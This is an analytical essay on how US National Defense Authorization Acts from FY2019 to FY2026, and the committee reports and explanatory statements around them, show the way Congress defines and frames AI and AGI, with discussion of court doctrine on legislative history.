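# Statutory Text and Committee Report Language as Evidence of How Congress Frames Advanced AI

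## How a defense bill is made and what documents it leaves behind

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending, though it does not provide the money. The act for fiscal year (FY) 2026, which President Donald Trump signed on December 18, 2025, was the 65th in a row. Because the bill passes so reliably, members of Congress also attach legislation from other committees to it. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has gone through the annual defense bill.

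Section 1535 of the FY2026 act orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text, which uses the terms "frontier" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) without defining them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

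Readers have given very different weight to such words as evidence that Congress now sees AI differently. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), includes the new committee among the wins. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think the committee could push the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, but warn that Congress sometimes creates such committees more to send a signal than to get something done. Kraus gives it one paragraph in an account of an act that is mostly about adopting AI, making it safe and cutting ties with Chinese suppliers. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, mentions it once, in passing, and spends far more space on intelligence agencies and military contracting. These readers differ in emphasis more than they disagree outright, and some of the differences arise because one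 reader is asking what the Pentagon must now do and another what Congress has in mind.

The older view of AI, which is the baseline for judging any change, came largely from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the FY2019 act and which delivered its final report in 2021. Its members worried that the government was adopting AI too slowly and lacked people with the skills to use it, and that China might take the lead. AGI could seem irrelevant. In Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, tells a House Armed Services subcommittee that discussing AGI is a "distraction" from learning to apply existing AI.

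### The documents

A defense bill generates many documents on its way to the President, and most of them never have the force of law.

| Document | Who writes it | Who votes on it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee prints and chair's mark | Committee leaders and their staff | The committee, at markup | No |
| Reported bill | The committee | The full chamber, usually after amending it | No |
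| Committee report | The committee and its staff | Neither chamber | No, though officials usually follow its directions |
| House-passed and Senate-passed bills | Each chamber, by amending a committee's text | The chamber concerned | No |
| Final text | Leaders of the two armed services committees | Both chambers | Yes, once it becomes law |
| Joint explanatory statement | The negotiators of the final text | Neither chamber | Not as statute, but it has a recognized standing in carrying out the act |
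| Signing statement | The President | Nobody | Not as statute; it records how the administration will read the act |

### Drafts and markup

The cycle begins with the President's budget request, due around the first Monday in February. The administration often sends the committees legislative proposals with it, according to the *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary* counts 30 administration proposals in the FY2026 act, so a phrase in a defense act may have originated in the executive branch rather than in Congress.

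The armed services committees of the House and Senate then hold hearings and draft separate bills. Each committee has seven subcommittees. A subcommittee print, or mark, is a draft covering one subcommittee's subjects. The chair's mark covers the rest, such as general defense policy and the organization of the department. Members debate, amend and vote on these drafts at a meeting called a markup.

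For FY2026 the request came late, on May 2, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the House committee's chair, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released the prints and the chair's mark on July 11. The House subcommittees skipped their markups that year. The full committee met on July 15 and took up H.R. 3838, an acquisition bill already before it. It replaced the bill's text with the product of its markup and approved the result 55 to 2.

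The Senate committee had finished its bill six days earlier, on a 26 to 1 vote in closed session. It usually meets privately, and this time only its personnel subcommittee met in the open. Because there is no public committee debate to consult, anyone who wants to know why a phrase is in the Senate bill has to rely on the written report.

### The reported bill and the committee report

A markup leads to two documents that people often confuse. The reported bill is proposed law, and the committee files with it a report that discusses the bill in prose. The Senate committee filed its report, S.Rept. 119-39, on July 15, 2025, and the House committee filed H.Rept. 119-231 on August 19.

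Much of a report consists of routine material, such as a summary of each section, cost estimates, the committee's roll-call votes, and members' additional or dissenting views. The most important part for AI is what the committees call items of special interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA divides these into directive and nondirective items. In a directive item, also called directive report language, the committee tells a named official to do something by a date. In a nondirective item, the committee explains its views, worries or reasons, such as why it wants more money for a project.

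Directive report language is not legally binding. Officials nonetheless tend to treat it as a mandate from Congress and respond accordingly, and they have good reason to, because the same committee will be writing another bill next year. (How much weight judges give to committee reports is a separate and contested matter.)

Neither chamber votes on report language. The House prints for FY2026 contained directive report language next to the bill text, so committee members had it in front of them at markup. Once the bill leaves committee, the rest of the House can rewrite the bill but not the report. A sentence about frontier AI in H.Rept. 119-231 therefore has, at most, the backing of a committee in which 57 members voted, compared with 27 for the Senate report.

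### Floor amendments

In the House, a resolution from the Rules Committee sets which amendments members may offer. There can be hundreds, and the House agrees to many of them in batches. Members file proposals with the committee beforehand, and a filed amendment is evidence only of what its sponsor wants. For example, an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June 2026 would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon. Anyone searching for that phrase can find it in an official-looking document on a congressional website before any other member has voted for the amendment.

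The House took up H.R. 3838 on September 9, 2025, and passed it the next day, 231 to 196. The Senate began work on its own bill, S. 2296, on September 4. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee, offered a substitute that combined the committee's text with additional provisions, and senators considered dozens of further amendments before passing the bill 77 to 20 on October 9. The two long bills differed, and neither was yet law.

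### Negotiation, with or without a conference

The Constitution requires both chambers to approve identical text. Traditionally, each chamber appoints members to a conference committee, which settles the differences between the two versions in a conference report that both chambers must accept or reject whole. The FY2024 act went through conference, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) cites its conference report as H.Rept. 118-301.

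The FY2022, FY2023, FY2025 and FY2026 acts did not go through a formal conference. For FY2026, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated privately and released an agreed text on December 8, 2025. They presented it as a House amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill that the Senate had already passed, which let them skip the steps of a formal conference. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* recounts that the FY2025 act was enacted through another unrelated bill, H.R. 5009.

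Reusing a bill this way can make its dates misleading. AGORA gives March 14, 2025 as the day section 1535 was "proposed", months before either committee had released a draft. That date comes from S. 1071 before it was reused for the defense bill. Senator Mike Rounds did not introduce his own bill for an AGI committee, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), until July 31.

People in Washington still talk as though there had been a conference. The House committee put "conference text" in the title of its summary, and ARI says another AI provision "survived conference" with its help. "Dropped in conference" is also partly a figure of speech for these years, meaning that a provision was in the House or Senate bill but is not in the final one.

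The versions of a bill do not show who removed a provision. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* gives an example from outside AI. Both chambers had voted to make the military's health insurance cover fertility treatment, and the armed services leaders had approved the provision in what the newspaper calls an "informal conference". Speaker Mike Johnson then removed it. A reader who had only the bills would see that both chambers had agreed to the provision and that the final bill lacked it, and might well conclude that Congress had changed its mind.

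The House approved the negotiated text on December 10, 312 to 112. The Senate accepted it without changes on December 17, 77 to 20, the same margin as in October. The President signed it the next day as Public Law 119-60, 78 days into the fiscal year it was meant to govern. The average delay since FY1977 is 45 days.

### The joint explanatory statement

The negotiators also publish an account of their agreement, which after a formal conference is called the joint explanatory statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Conference Reports and Joint Explanatory Statements* compares it to a committee's report explaining its bill. It normally includes a section headed "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", the official list of provisions left out of the final bill.

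Without a conference there is, strictly, no conference statement, so Congress has supplied a substitute. The Congressional Record's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the National Defense Authorization Act* (2013) shows that section 4 of the FY2014 act gave the negotiators' statement the same effect, in carrying out the law, as one from a conference committee. The FY2026 statement has the same standing and appeared in the *Congressional Record*, the official journal of proceedings, on December 10, 2025.

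The FY2026 act also contains the yearly authorization for the intelligence agencies, as Division F. The intelligence committees wrote a separate statement for that division and published it in the Congressional Record (2025) of December 12. They wrote that the executive branch "shall comply with" all direction in their two committee reports, but this order is in the statement, not the statute. The committees' classified schedule of spending authorizations, however, has the status of law because section 6102 of the act incorporates it.

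### Legal force and evidence of framing

A reader can examine a phrase in any of these documents for its legal force, meaning what someone now has to do because of it. A reader can also examine it for its framing, meaning how the people who wrote it define AI, what problem they think AI poses and what they want done about it. The two answers can conflict, and using one to settle the other causes a good deal of confusion.

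Only the enacted text, and anything it incorporates, is legally binding. Section 6602 of the FY2026 act requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs. In their statement, the intelligence committees said they believed this should at a minimum include recording where training data came from, testing systems in real-world conditions, and setting terms for retraining or retiring them. An agency head who tracks performance but does not record where the training data came from would go against the committees' view, but would breach the statute only if "track and evaluate" is read to require that record.

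Officials sometimes fail to carry out duties imposed by statute, yet they routinely deliver briefings that only report language calls for. In the same statement, the committees complained that a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, required by the previous year's act, still did not exist about a year later. The President may also contest a statutory duty. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2025) announced that the administration would read section 3111, on the form of budget requests, in a way that did not impair presidential control of the executive branch.

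Nonbinding documents are often better evidence of framing than statutes. A statute seldom includes the reasons for its provisions, whereas a nondirective item in a committee report may consist almost entirely of reasons. Statutory text is also hard to attribute, because administration officials, lobbyists, individual senators and committee staff may all have contributed to a section. Members then cast a single vote on the whole act, which for FY2026 runs to 1,259 pages by Kraus's count. The 312 representatives who voted for it did not all endorse the idea that AGI is coming, and some will not have known that the act mentioned AGI.

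One advantage of enacted text as evidence is that everyone who could have removed it let it stand. The fertility provision shows that such people use their power even against the stated wishes of both chambers. The presence of "artificial general intelligence" in the law therefore suggests that none of them found the term objectionable enough to strike. This is evidence that they tolerated the term, not that they were convinced of it, but it still has some value given that a witness before a defense subcommittee could once dismiss the term.

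Text dropped from a bill needs more careful interpretation. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the FY2026 bill defined AGI in terms of systems with the potential to equal or surpass human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. That definition has no legal force. It is good evidence of what its drafters meant by the term, but much weaker evidence of what the negotiators meant when they kept the term and left out the definition.

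## What courts, agencies and congressional staff make of committee reports

Section 1535 doesn't define AGI, so anyone who wants to know what the term covers has to look outside the act. A committee report is an obvious source, but lawyers have argued for decades about whether it is a proper one. Judges, officials and the congressional staff who write bills tend to give different answers, partly because they use reports for different purposes.

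Nearly all courts agree that an official has no legal duty to follow an instruction that appears only in a committee report, but they disagree about whether a judge may use a report to interpret the act itself.

### The case for the enacted text alone

The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes two theories that dominate how American judges read statutes. Purposivists ask what problem Congress was trying to solve and prefer the reading that helps solve it. Textualists ask how an ordinary member of Congress, or any reasonable reader, would have understood the words. Both want to carry out the will of Congress, and both accept that it is usually impossible to discover what Congress actually intended about the particular dispute before a court.

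Textualists give the words of an act an authority that nothing else has, because both chambers voted on them. Schellhammer's *Defining the Court's Role as Faithful Agent in Statutory Interpretation* quotes a 1989 opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia sought the meaning "most likely to have been understood by the whole Congress", even if some group of members could be shown to have meant something else.

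Textualists also argue that a statute may draw a line in an odd place because a legislator demanded it in exchange for a vote. If a judge later relies on one committee's explanation to move the line, one side gets what it failed to win in the negotiation. This concern has some force for defense bills, whose final text is negotiated in private. The negotiators of the FY2026 act may have left AGI undefined because they could not agree on a definition. If so, a reader who borrows one from an earlier draft is undoing their compromise.

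The leading case on report language and agencies concerns a program that the Indian Health Service ran in the Southwest from 1978 to 1985 for Native American children with disabilities. Congress gave the Service a lump sum each year and never set money aside for the program by law. But the Service kept Congress informed about the program, and in 1982 the House Appropriations Committee wrote in a report that it was pleased to hear of its success. In 1985 the Service stopped treating the children directly and moved the staff to a nationwide effort. Children eligible for the program sued. A federal appeals court conceded that no statute mentioned the program, but found that it could review the decision because of the repeated references in congressional documents, together with the government's special relationship with Native Americans.

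The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). Justice David Souter wrote that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting it in the statute, indications in committee reports of how the agency should spend it "do not establish any legal requirements". Congress can always restrict an agency's spending, but it has to do so in the law itself. Souter took the principle from a 1975 decision by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. That decision rejected a complaint from the aircraft maker LTV Aerospace that the Navy had chosen a different kind of fighter from the one congressional negotiators had called for in their report.

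*Lincoln* concerns how an agency divides appropriated money, and the NDAA appropriates none, so the case is not an exact match for a committee's demand for a briefing on AI. But Souter also cited an earlier ruling that statements in committee reports do not have the force of law, and that point does not depend on appropriations. Lawrence (2024) criticizes another part of the decision, the presumption that courts may not review how an agency divides a lump sum. Lawrence argues that the Court invented the "tradition" of refusing review that it relied on, and that agencies' choices now escape scrutiny however arbitrary they are. Even if courts accepted this criticism and began to review whether such choices were lawful and reasonable, committee report language would still not bind agencies.

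An agency can also lose in court by relying on report language. In the 1990s the government promised to pay certain administrative costs of tribes that ran their own health services. It then refused to pay in full, arguing that Congress had not appropriated enough money and citing committee reports that had earmarked limited amounts for these costs. The tribes won in the Supreme Court in *Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma v. Leavitt* (2005), because the appropriations acts contained no such limit and the restrictions in the reports were not legally binding. Justice Stephen Breyer, one of the Court's best-known defenders of legislative history, wrote the opinion, and no justice dissented. Scalia agreed that the reports could not bind the government, but he declined to join a passage in which Breyer cited a Senate committee report as evidence of a statute's meaning.

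*Exxon Mobil v. Allapattah*, decided later the same year, was entirely about that second disagreement. Gas station owners had sued Exxon for overcharging them for fuel. At the time, federal courts could hear such a case between citizens of different states only if more than $50,000 was at stake, and some of the owners had smaller claims. The text of a 1990 statute seemed to let federal courts hear the smaller claims alongside the larger ones, but the House committee report described the changes as modest and indicated that the old rule for class actions would survive.

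Five justices found the text unambiguous and followed it, holding that they did not need the legislative history. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion criticized legislative history anyway. Kennedy complained that it is often murky and contradictory, so judges can pick out the remarks they like and ignore the rest. He also warned that if courts rely on reports, committee members who do not represent the whole chamber, or unelected staff and lobbyists, can use a report to obtain what they could not get into the statute. The case was an unusually clear example, because three law professors who had helped draft the provision had acknowledged that it should have dealt with the problem explicitly and that the legislative history was an attempt to correct the oversight.

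Schellhammer reads the decision as a strong endorsement of textualism, but notes that the majority never explained how unclear a text must be before a judge may look beyond it. Kennedy noted that members of the Court disagreed about whether legislative history is unreliable in every case, but he did not settle the question.

The present Supreme Court is, if anything, more attached to text. In *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026), six justices held that investors could not sue under a provision of a 1940 investment law that did not plainly give them that right. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Court had once been ready to supply remedies to serve a statute's purpose, but now examines the statute's text and structure instead. She also relied on the idea that when Congress changes the language of a law, it has usually changed the meaning. In that case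 Congress had amended a law already in force. The idea is much less secure when applied to draft wording that never became law.

### The case for reports as evidence of meaning

Purposivists reply that an act is the product of an institution, and that a judge who wants to respect Congress should pay attention to how it works. Members cannot read every page of every bill, so they divide the work among committees and rely on each committee to explain what it has done. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the purposivist view, a court that ignores those explanations ignores what legislators regard as their work product.

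Justice John Paul Stevens made a version of this argument in his dissent in *Allapattah*. He thought judges should be accountable to all reliable evidence of what Congress intended, and he found the legislative history of the 1990 statute uncommonly clear. He also argued that ambiguity was a poor test for deciding when to consult other evidence, because the justices could not agree on whether the text was ambiguous. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in a separate dissent, reached the same result as Stevens by reading the statute against older rules about federal jurisdiction. She noted that the House report was consistent with that result but deliberately did not rely on it. She and the majority both read the text closely and still disagreed about what it meant.

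Much of this dispute depends on facts about Congress that lawyers on both sides used to assume. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), by the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman, surveyed 137 congressional counsels from both chambers, both parties and a range of committees about how they draft laws and how they expect courts and agencies to interpret them. Republican and Democratic counsels alike regarded legislative history as the most important tool for understanding a statute apart from the text. They considered committee reports and conference reports among the most reliable kinds of legislative history, well ahead of ordinary floor speeches. More than half said that drafters rarely or never consult dictionaries, which textualist judges often use to establish a word's ordinary meaning.

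These results count against the textualist view that Congress expresses itself only in enacted words. If drafters explain their bills in reports and expect agencies to read them, someone who reads only the statute will miss part of what the drafters were trying to communicate. The counsels also described committees drafting separate parts of a large bill without much coordination of terms, so the same phrase may have different meanings in two titles of a long act such as the NDAA.

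Gluck and Bressman surveyed congressional staff, who have some reason to think well of committee reports because they write them. The staff's ranking is good evidence of what drafters consider reliable, but it does not establish that the members who voted for a bill had read the report or agreed with it, which is what a textualist most wants to know. The survey also predates the appearance of AGI in defense bills by more than a decade.

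### The case for watching what officials do

Few of the AI provisions in a defense act are likely to come before a judge. Most order the Pentagon to set something up or to tell Congress about something, and it is hard to say who would sue if the Pentagon did not comply. As Barrett wrote in *Saba*, a statute gives private parties a right to sue only if its language protects a particular class of people, and the Court has found that a provision phrased as a directive to a federal agency does not do this. An order to brief the armed services committees is clearly such a directive, so an outside group that wanted the briefing would probably have no claim under the act, whether the order was in the statute or in a report.

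If that is right, the legal difference between statute and report matters less in practice than how officials behave. The Congressional Research Service's judgment that officials "generally regard" directive report language as a mandate deserves weight because its analysts work with Congress every day. But the judgment appears in a two-page primer with no figures on how many reports the department delivers, or how late or thorough they are, so "generally" could cover many late or perfunctory answers.

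Agencies comply with committee reports for political reasons, which the Supreme Court recognized even while denying that reports bind anyone. In *Lincoln*, Souter wrote that an agency that ignores what Congress expects may face "grave political consequences". An armed services committee can summon the official to a hearing or write its request into the next year's statute. Agencies evidently also take report language very seriously when it supports their position, as in *Cherokee Nation*, where government lawyers defended limits that came from committee reports against tribes with signed contracts.

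Statutes depend on some of the same pressures, as the overdue working group on Ukraine shows. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* records that the two intelligence committees repeatedly asked about the group and got no satisfactory response. In the same statement, the committees directed the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up the group within 30 days of the FY2026 act becoming law and to brief them within 60. Officials had neglected a legal duty, and the committees tried to enforce it with an instruction that has less legal force than the duty. That choice suggests they expected such instructions to have some effect.

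The same statement shows how pointed such directions can be. The committees gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to brief them on the Director's Initiatives Group, including a list of everyone who had worked in it since its creation and where the money for them came from. The request makes the committees' worries clear, and refusing it would be unwise even without a statute requiring the briefing.

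How officials respond to committee report instructions is a good guide to which instructions matter, but it is indirect evidence of how Congress sees AI. An official who delivers a briefing on time may do so out of fear, habit or courtesy, and would probably also deliver one on a subject that only one member cared about.

### What the "same effect" clause does

When there has been no formal conference, an explanatory statement's legal standing depends on a standard clause. In the statement for the intelligence division of the FY2026 act, the committees claimed that their explanation had "the same effect with respect to the implementation of the Act" as one from a conference. Committees cannot give a statement legal standing merely by claiming it, so it matters where the clause appears. In the FY2014 defense act, it was in section 4 of the statute, which both chambers voted on.

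Under the clause, officials carrying out the act are to treat the negotiators' account as they would one from a real conference, so they can't discount it because no conference took place. Judges who give weight to conference statements have a reason to give this one as much, but those who give them no weight can treat this one the same way, because the clause only gives it the "same effect".

The FY2026 intelligence statement is not itself law. If Congress had intended everything in it to bind like a statute, it could have incorporated the whole document into the act, as it did with the classified schedule of spending.

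The FY2023 act, for example, created an office in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to support the wellbeing of the agency's workforce and required the CIA director to assign it "a sufficient number of individuals". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany Division F* explains that the committees deliberately left a minimum out of the statute because the agency needed flexibility. It adds that they "fully expect" the office to have at least ten full-time staff, and directs the agency to tell them promptly if it falls below that number.

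If the director assigned eight people, he or she would defy a clear expectation and owe the committees an explanation, but would break the law only if eight were not sufficient for the work. The clause does not settle that question for either a purposivist or a textualist judge. A purposivist might well treat the committees' figure as evidence of what "sufficient" meant, but would still have to deal with their choice not to put it in the statute. A textualist would look at the work and the ordinary meaning of the word.

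The FY2023 statement used the same formula, almost word for word, and the same introductory paragraphs about classified annexes and compliance with committee reports. Anyone comparing these documents across years has to discount such boilerplate, because a forceful phrase copied from an earlier statement is poor evidence that Congress has become more forceful.

### Whose view a report states

Courts distrust reports largely because a few people can write them in the name of many. Bell's *R-E-S-P-E-C-T* lists the excessive influence of congressional staff and of minorities in the legislature among the problems that textualists hope to solve by ignoring legislative history. This objection is serious for judges because people may lose a case over the meaning a judge imposes, so the judge needs a source with the authority to bind them.

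Someone studying how lawmakers frame AI has the more modest task of finding out who in Congress thought what. A report can be excellent evidence of this even if it has no authority. The possibility of manipulation can also make it more informative. If a staff member fails to get a sentence about frontier models into a bill and then works hard to get it into the report, that person evidently cares about the subject, but it would be a mistake to attribute the concern to all 535 members of Congress.

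Members can file additional or dissenting views under their own names, and these are the best evidence in the report of what individual members believe. The committee also records most of its roll-call votes in the report, but these are on the bill and its amendments, and members may support a bill while disliking its report.

The source of an item of special interest is harder to identify. If the item first appeared in a House subcommittee's print, it probably began with that subcommittee's leaders or staff, or with a member who asked them for it. The full committee then had a chance to object. If the item survived, its framing can fairly be called the committee's own in the sense that the committee was willing to publish it, though some members may never have considered it. The Senate committee drafts mostly behind closed doors, so readers may have to guess even which subcommittee an item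 came from.

The wording may also have come from outside Congress. The professors in *Allapattah* are one example, and the administration regularly sends the armed services committees language of its own. If an advocacy group used a phrase in March and a committee used it in July, the group may have supplied it, but both may equally have taken it from the technology companies or the news. An early draft with the group's name on it, or an account from someone who was involved, is much stronger evidence than a match between words. (A group's own claim of credit is worth something, but advocates have reasons to exaggerate their influence.)

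An explanatory statement has even fewer identifiable authors. The intelligence committees' statement for FY2026 appeared in the Congressional Record (2025) on December 12, two days after the House passed the bill. Most of those who voted for the act can hardly have relied on the published text, though some representatives may have seen the statement earlier. It is safest to treat it as the view of the committees' leaders and their staff.

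In one passage, the committees expressed their sense that intelligence agencies should examine an AI system's training data, labeling methods and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) before adopting it. Agencies should also avoid, as far as practicable, any publicly available model found to contain information on Americans that its vendor obtained unlawfully. No court would treat this passage as a command, and the committees did not phrase it as one. But they made clear that they worried an agency might buy a product without knowing whether it was reliable or what had gone into it. A careful buyer would have the same worry about technology much older than AGI.

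## AI in the defense acts for fiscal years 2019 to 2025

Officials doubted the reliability of AI products long before 2025, and other ideas that seem new in the FY2026 papers may be just as old. To tell what is new, a reader has to know how earlier defense acts defined AI and what they required the Pentagon to do about it. This history starts with the FY2019 act, which contains both the definition that later acts reuse and the section that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

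### Section 238 and its definition of AI

Section 238 aims to get AI into use. The text, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), requires the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's efforts to "develop, mature, and transition" AI technologies into operations, and to put a senior official in charge within a year. The official must write a strategic plan and use whatever flexibility hiring and purchasing rules allow to speed up the work. The drafters evidently assumed that useful AI already existed and that the department was slow to apply it.

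The official's duties also included assessing AI-based threats and helping to write ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations. Congress was therefore already addressing adversaries' AI and the ethics of military AI in the defense act in 2018, so the appearance of either topic in a later act does not by itself show a new outlook.

Section 238 seems to combine ideas from both chambers. Section 226 of the U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) already had the title that section 238 later took. A U.S. House of Representatives draft, *H.R. 5515* (2018), instead proposed an "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Policy and Oversight Council" to improve policy and procedures across the department. Section 238 doesn't create this council, but it requires the new official to convene colleagues regularly for the same purposes,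 in nearly the same words. A search of the final section for the council's name would miss that the negotiators kept most of the idea.

Subsection (g) defines AI for the purposes of the section. It lists five things that the term "includes":

1. a system that can handle varied and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and gets better when given data;
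2. a system, whether software, hardware or something else, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures (blueprints for the parts of a mind) and neural networks (programs, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn from examples);
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
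5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, reasoning, deciding and acting.

Because the verb is "includes", a system might count as AI even if it matches none of these descriptions. In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an analysis for a collection on legal definitions of AI, Dalton thinks the drafters chose to be comprehensive rather than precise. This had practical advantages, since a broad definition let the new official oversee very different programs and was likely to cover techniques not yet invented. But Dalton points out that the definition has no thresholds. It leaves open how much human oversight is "significant", and it could cover simple statistical models that few engineers would call AI, which encourages contractors to relabel ordinary software as AI.

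### Whether the definition already covered human-like systems

The definition of AI in section 238(g) almost certainly covered AGI in the legal sense. An AGI, if someone built one, would solve tasks requiring human-like cognition and learning, so it would meet the definition without any amendment. Section 1535 of the FY2026 act depends on this. In AGORA's copy of the text, that section takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) and then refers to AI systems that might "approach or achieve" AGI.

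The 2018 definition does not distinguish an AGI from any other AI. Its examples of systems "designed to think or act like a human" include neural networks, which by 2018 were already doing modest jobs such as labeling photographs. A program that picks out trucks in drone footage would qualify as readily as an AGI. "Human-like" in this text describes the kind of task or design, and the definition does not depend on how well the system performs. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019), an early attempt to match each part of the definition to a scale of AI levels, places the first part at "Level B through D".

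Dalton asks whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit comfortably within a definition written before they became prominent. They seem to, since they are neural networks that learn from data. But the definition does not help an official who wants to treat the most capable models differently from the rest.

The drafters could have used wording that made this distinction. In December 2017 Representative John Delaney and six colleagues from both parties introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill to create an advisory committee under the Department of Commerce. Its five-part definition of AI closely matches section 238(g). The bill also defines "artificial general intelligence" as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviors, and "narrow artificial intelligence"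 as systems for particular applications, such as translation or self-driving vehicles.

The match is too close to be a coincidence. Section 238(g) is based either on Delaney's bill or on a source that both share. If it is based on the bill, its drafters left out AGI and a sentence stating that the more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it can be said to use AI. Their reasons are not on record. One plausible explanation is that an official with a year to write a plan for fielding AI had little use for a category of systems that did not exist.

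A bill introduced eight years before the FY2026 act had already used and defined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The bill called for advice on AGI and narrow AI together, covering competitiveness, jobs, education, bias, privacy and the needs of rural areas, so its use of the term does not show that the sponsors were preoccupied with human-level AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) noted that the definition of AI in section 238(g) applied only to section 238 and that the US government still had no official definition. Section 238(f) required the Secretary of Defense to adopt a definition for the whole department by August 13, 2019. Later drafters nonetheless referred back to subsection (g), and Dalton describes it as a template for federal definitions outside defense as well. This reuse is weak evidence that Congress's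 view of AI stayed the same, because citing an existing definition lets drafters avoid arguing over a new one.

### The commission and the FY2021 act

Section 1051 of the FY2019 act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an independent body outside the Pentagon. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), it required a report with recommendations within six months. The commissioners were to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI and machine learning. Here too the drafters treated progress in AI as something the government should bring about. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), from the think tank CNAS, read sections 238 and 1051 together as evidence that lawmakers had noticed emerging concerns about partnerships with private companies, ethics and competition with China.

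Congress created the commission in one defense act, and by March 2020 the commission was drafting text for the next ones. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), issued that month, has an appendix of draft legislative language. The commissioners wanted more money for research, faster use of AI in the Pentagon, a stronger workforce, American leadership in AI hardware, cooperation with allies and "ethical and responsible AI". In their covering letter, they mention surveillance and swarms of drones, and describe the commission's aim as helping the country "win the AI competition".

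Congress enacted similar provisions in the FY2021 act. Section 232 raised the position of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. According to an online summary, *DOD: Modification of joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition Activities*, the center's director would now report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, instead of its chief information officer. The summary also notes a greater emphasis on acquiring and developing "mature" AI. The center's higher position suggests that AI had become more important to the committees, but the word "mature" shows that they still had working products in mind.

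The larger addition was the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as Division E of the FY2021 defense act. It set up a government-wide program whose purposes, listed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), are to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in "trustworthy" AI, prepare workers for AI throughout the economy, and coordinate research among civilian, defense and intelligence agencies.

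Division E defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. It omits the comparisons with human thought that run through the 2018 definition in section 238(g). According to ETO AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act*, Division E also defines machine learning as an application of AI in which systems improve from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed".

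The 2018 definition remained in force, and later drafters went on citing it, so Congress probably did not give up on human-like AI in 2021 and return to it in 2025. More likely, different committees wrote different parts of a long act without settling on common terms, as congressional counsels told Gluck and Bressman they often do. Treating either definition as the view of Congress as a whole is therefore risky.

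The acts before and after the FY2021 act were more routine. In the FY2020 act, Congress asked for a strategy to educate service members about AI, and in the FY2022 act it called for a pilot program on collections of data for developing military AI.

### The FY2023 and FY2024 acts

President Joe Biden signed the FY2023 act on December 23, 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the negotiators had essentially finished it before the public had tried a capable chatbot. It included the Advancing American AI Act, which applies to the civilian government and borrows the section 238(g) definition. One of the AI act's main requirements is that agencies keep inventories of how they use AI. An inventory suits many separate applications, each with a purpose and a responsible office, better than it suits one general-purpose model that thousands of employees use for different things.

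The FY2024 act, signed a year later, was the first that Congress wrote entirely after ChatGPT's release. Much of it continued earlier work to organize the Pentagon to use AI. ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521* describes a new council, under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, that must report to the Secretary and to Congress at least once every 18 months. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions*, the act also raised the limit on annual purchases by this officer's organization from $75 million to $125 million.

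Two shorter provisions introduced vocabulary that would have been unusual in a defense act before 2023. Section 1543, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code, orders a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks "generative artificial intelligence", meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognize such content later. Section 1543 treats some of what AI produces as a nuisance or a threat, which was a new concern for a defense act. Section 238 was written out of concern about having too little AI.

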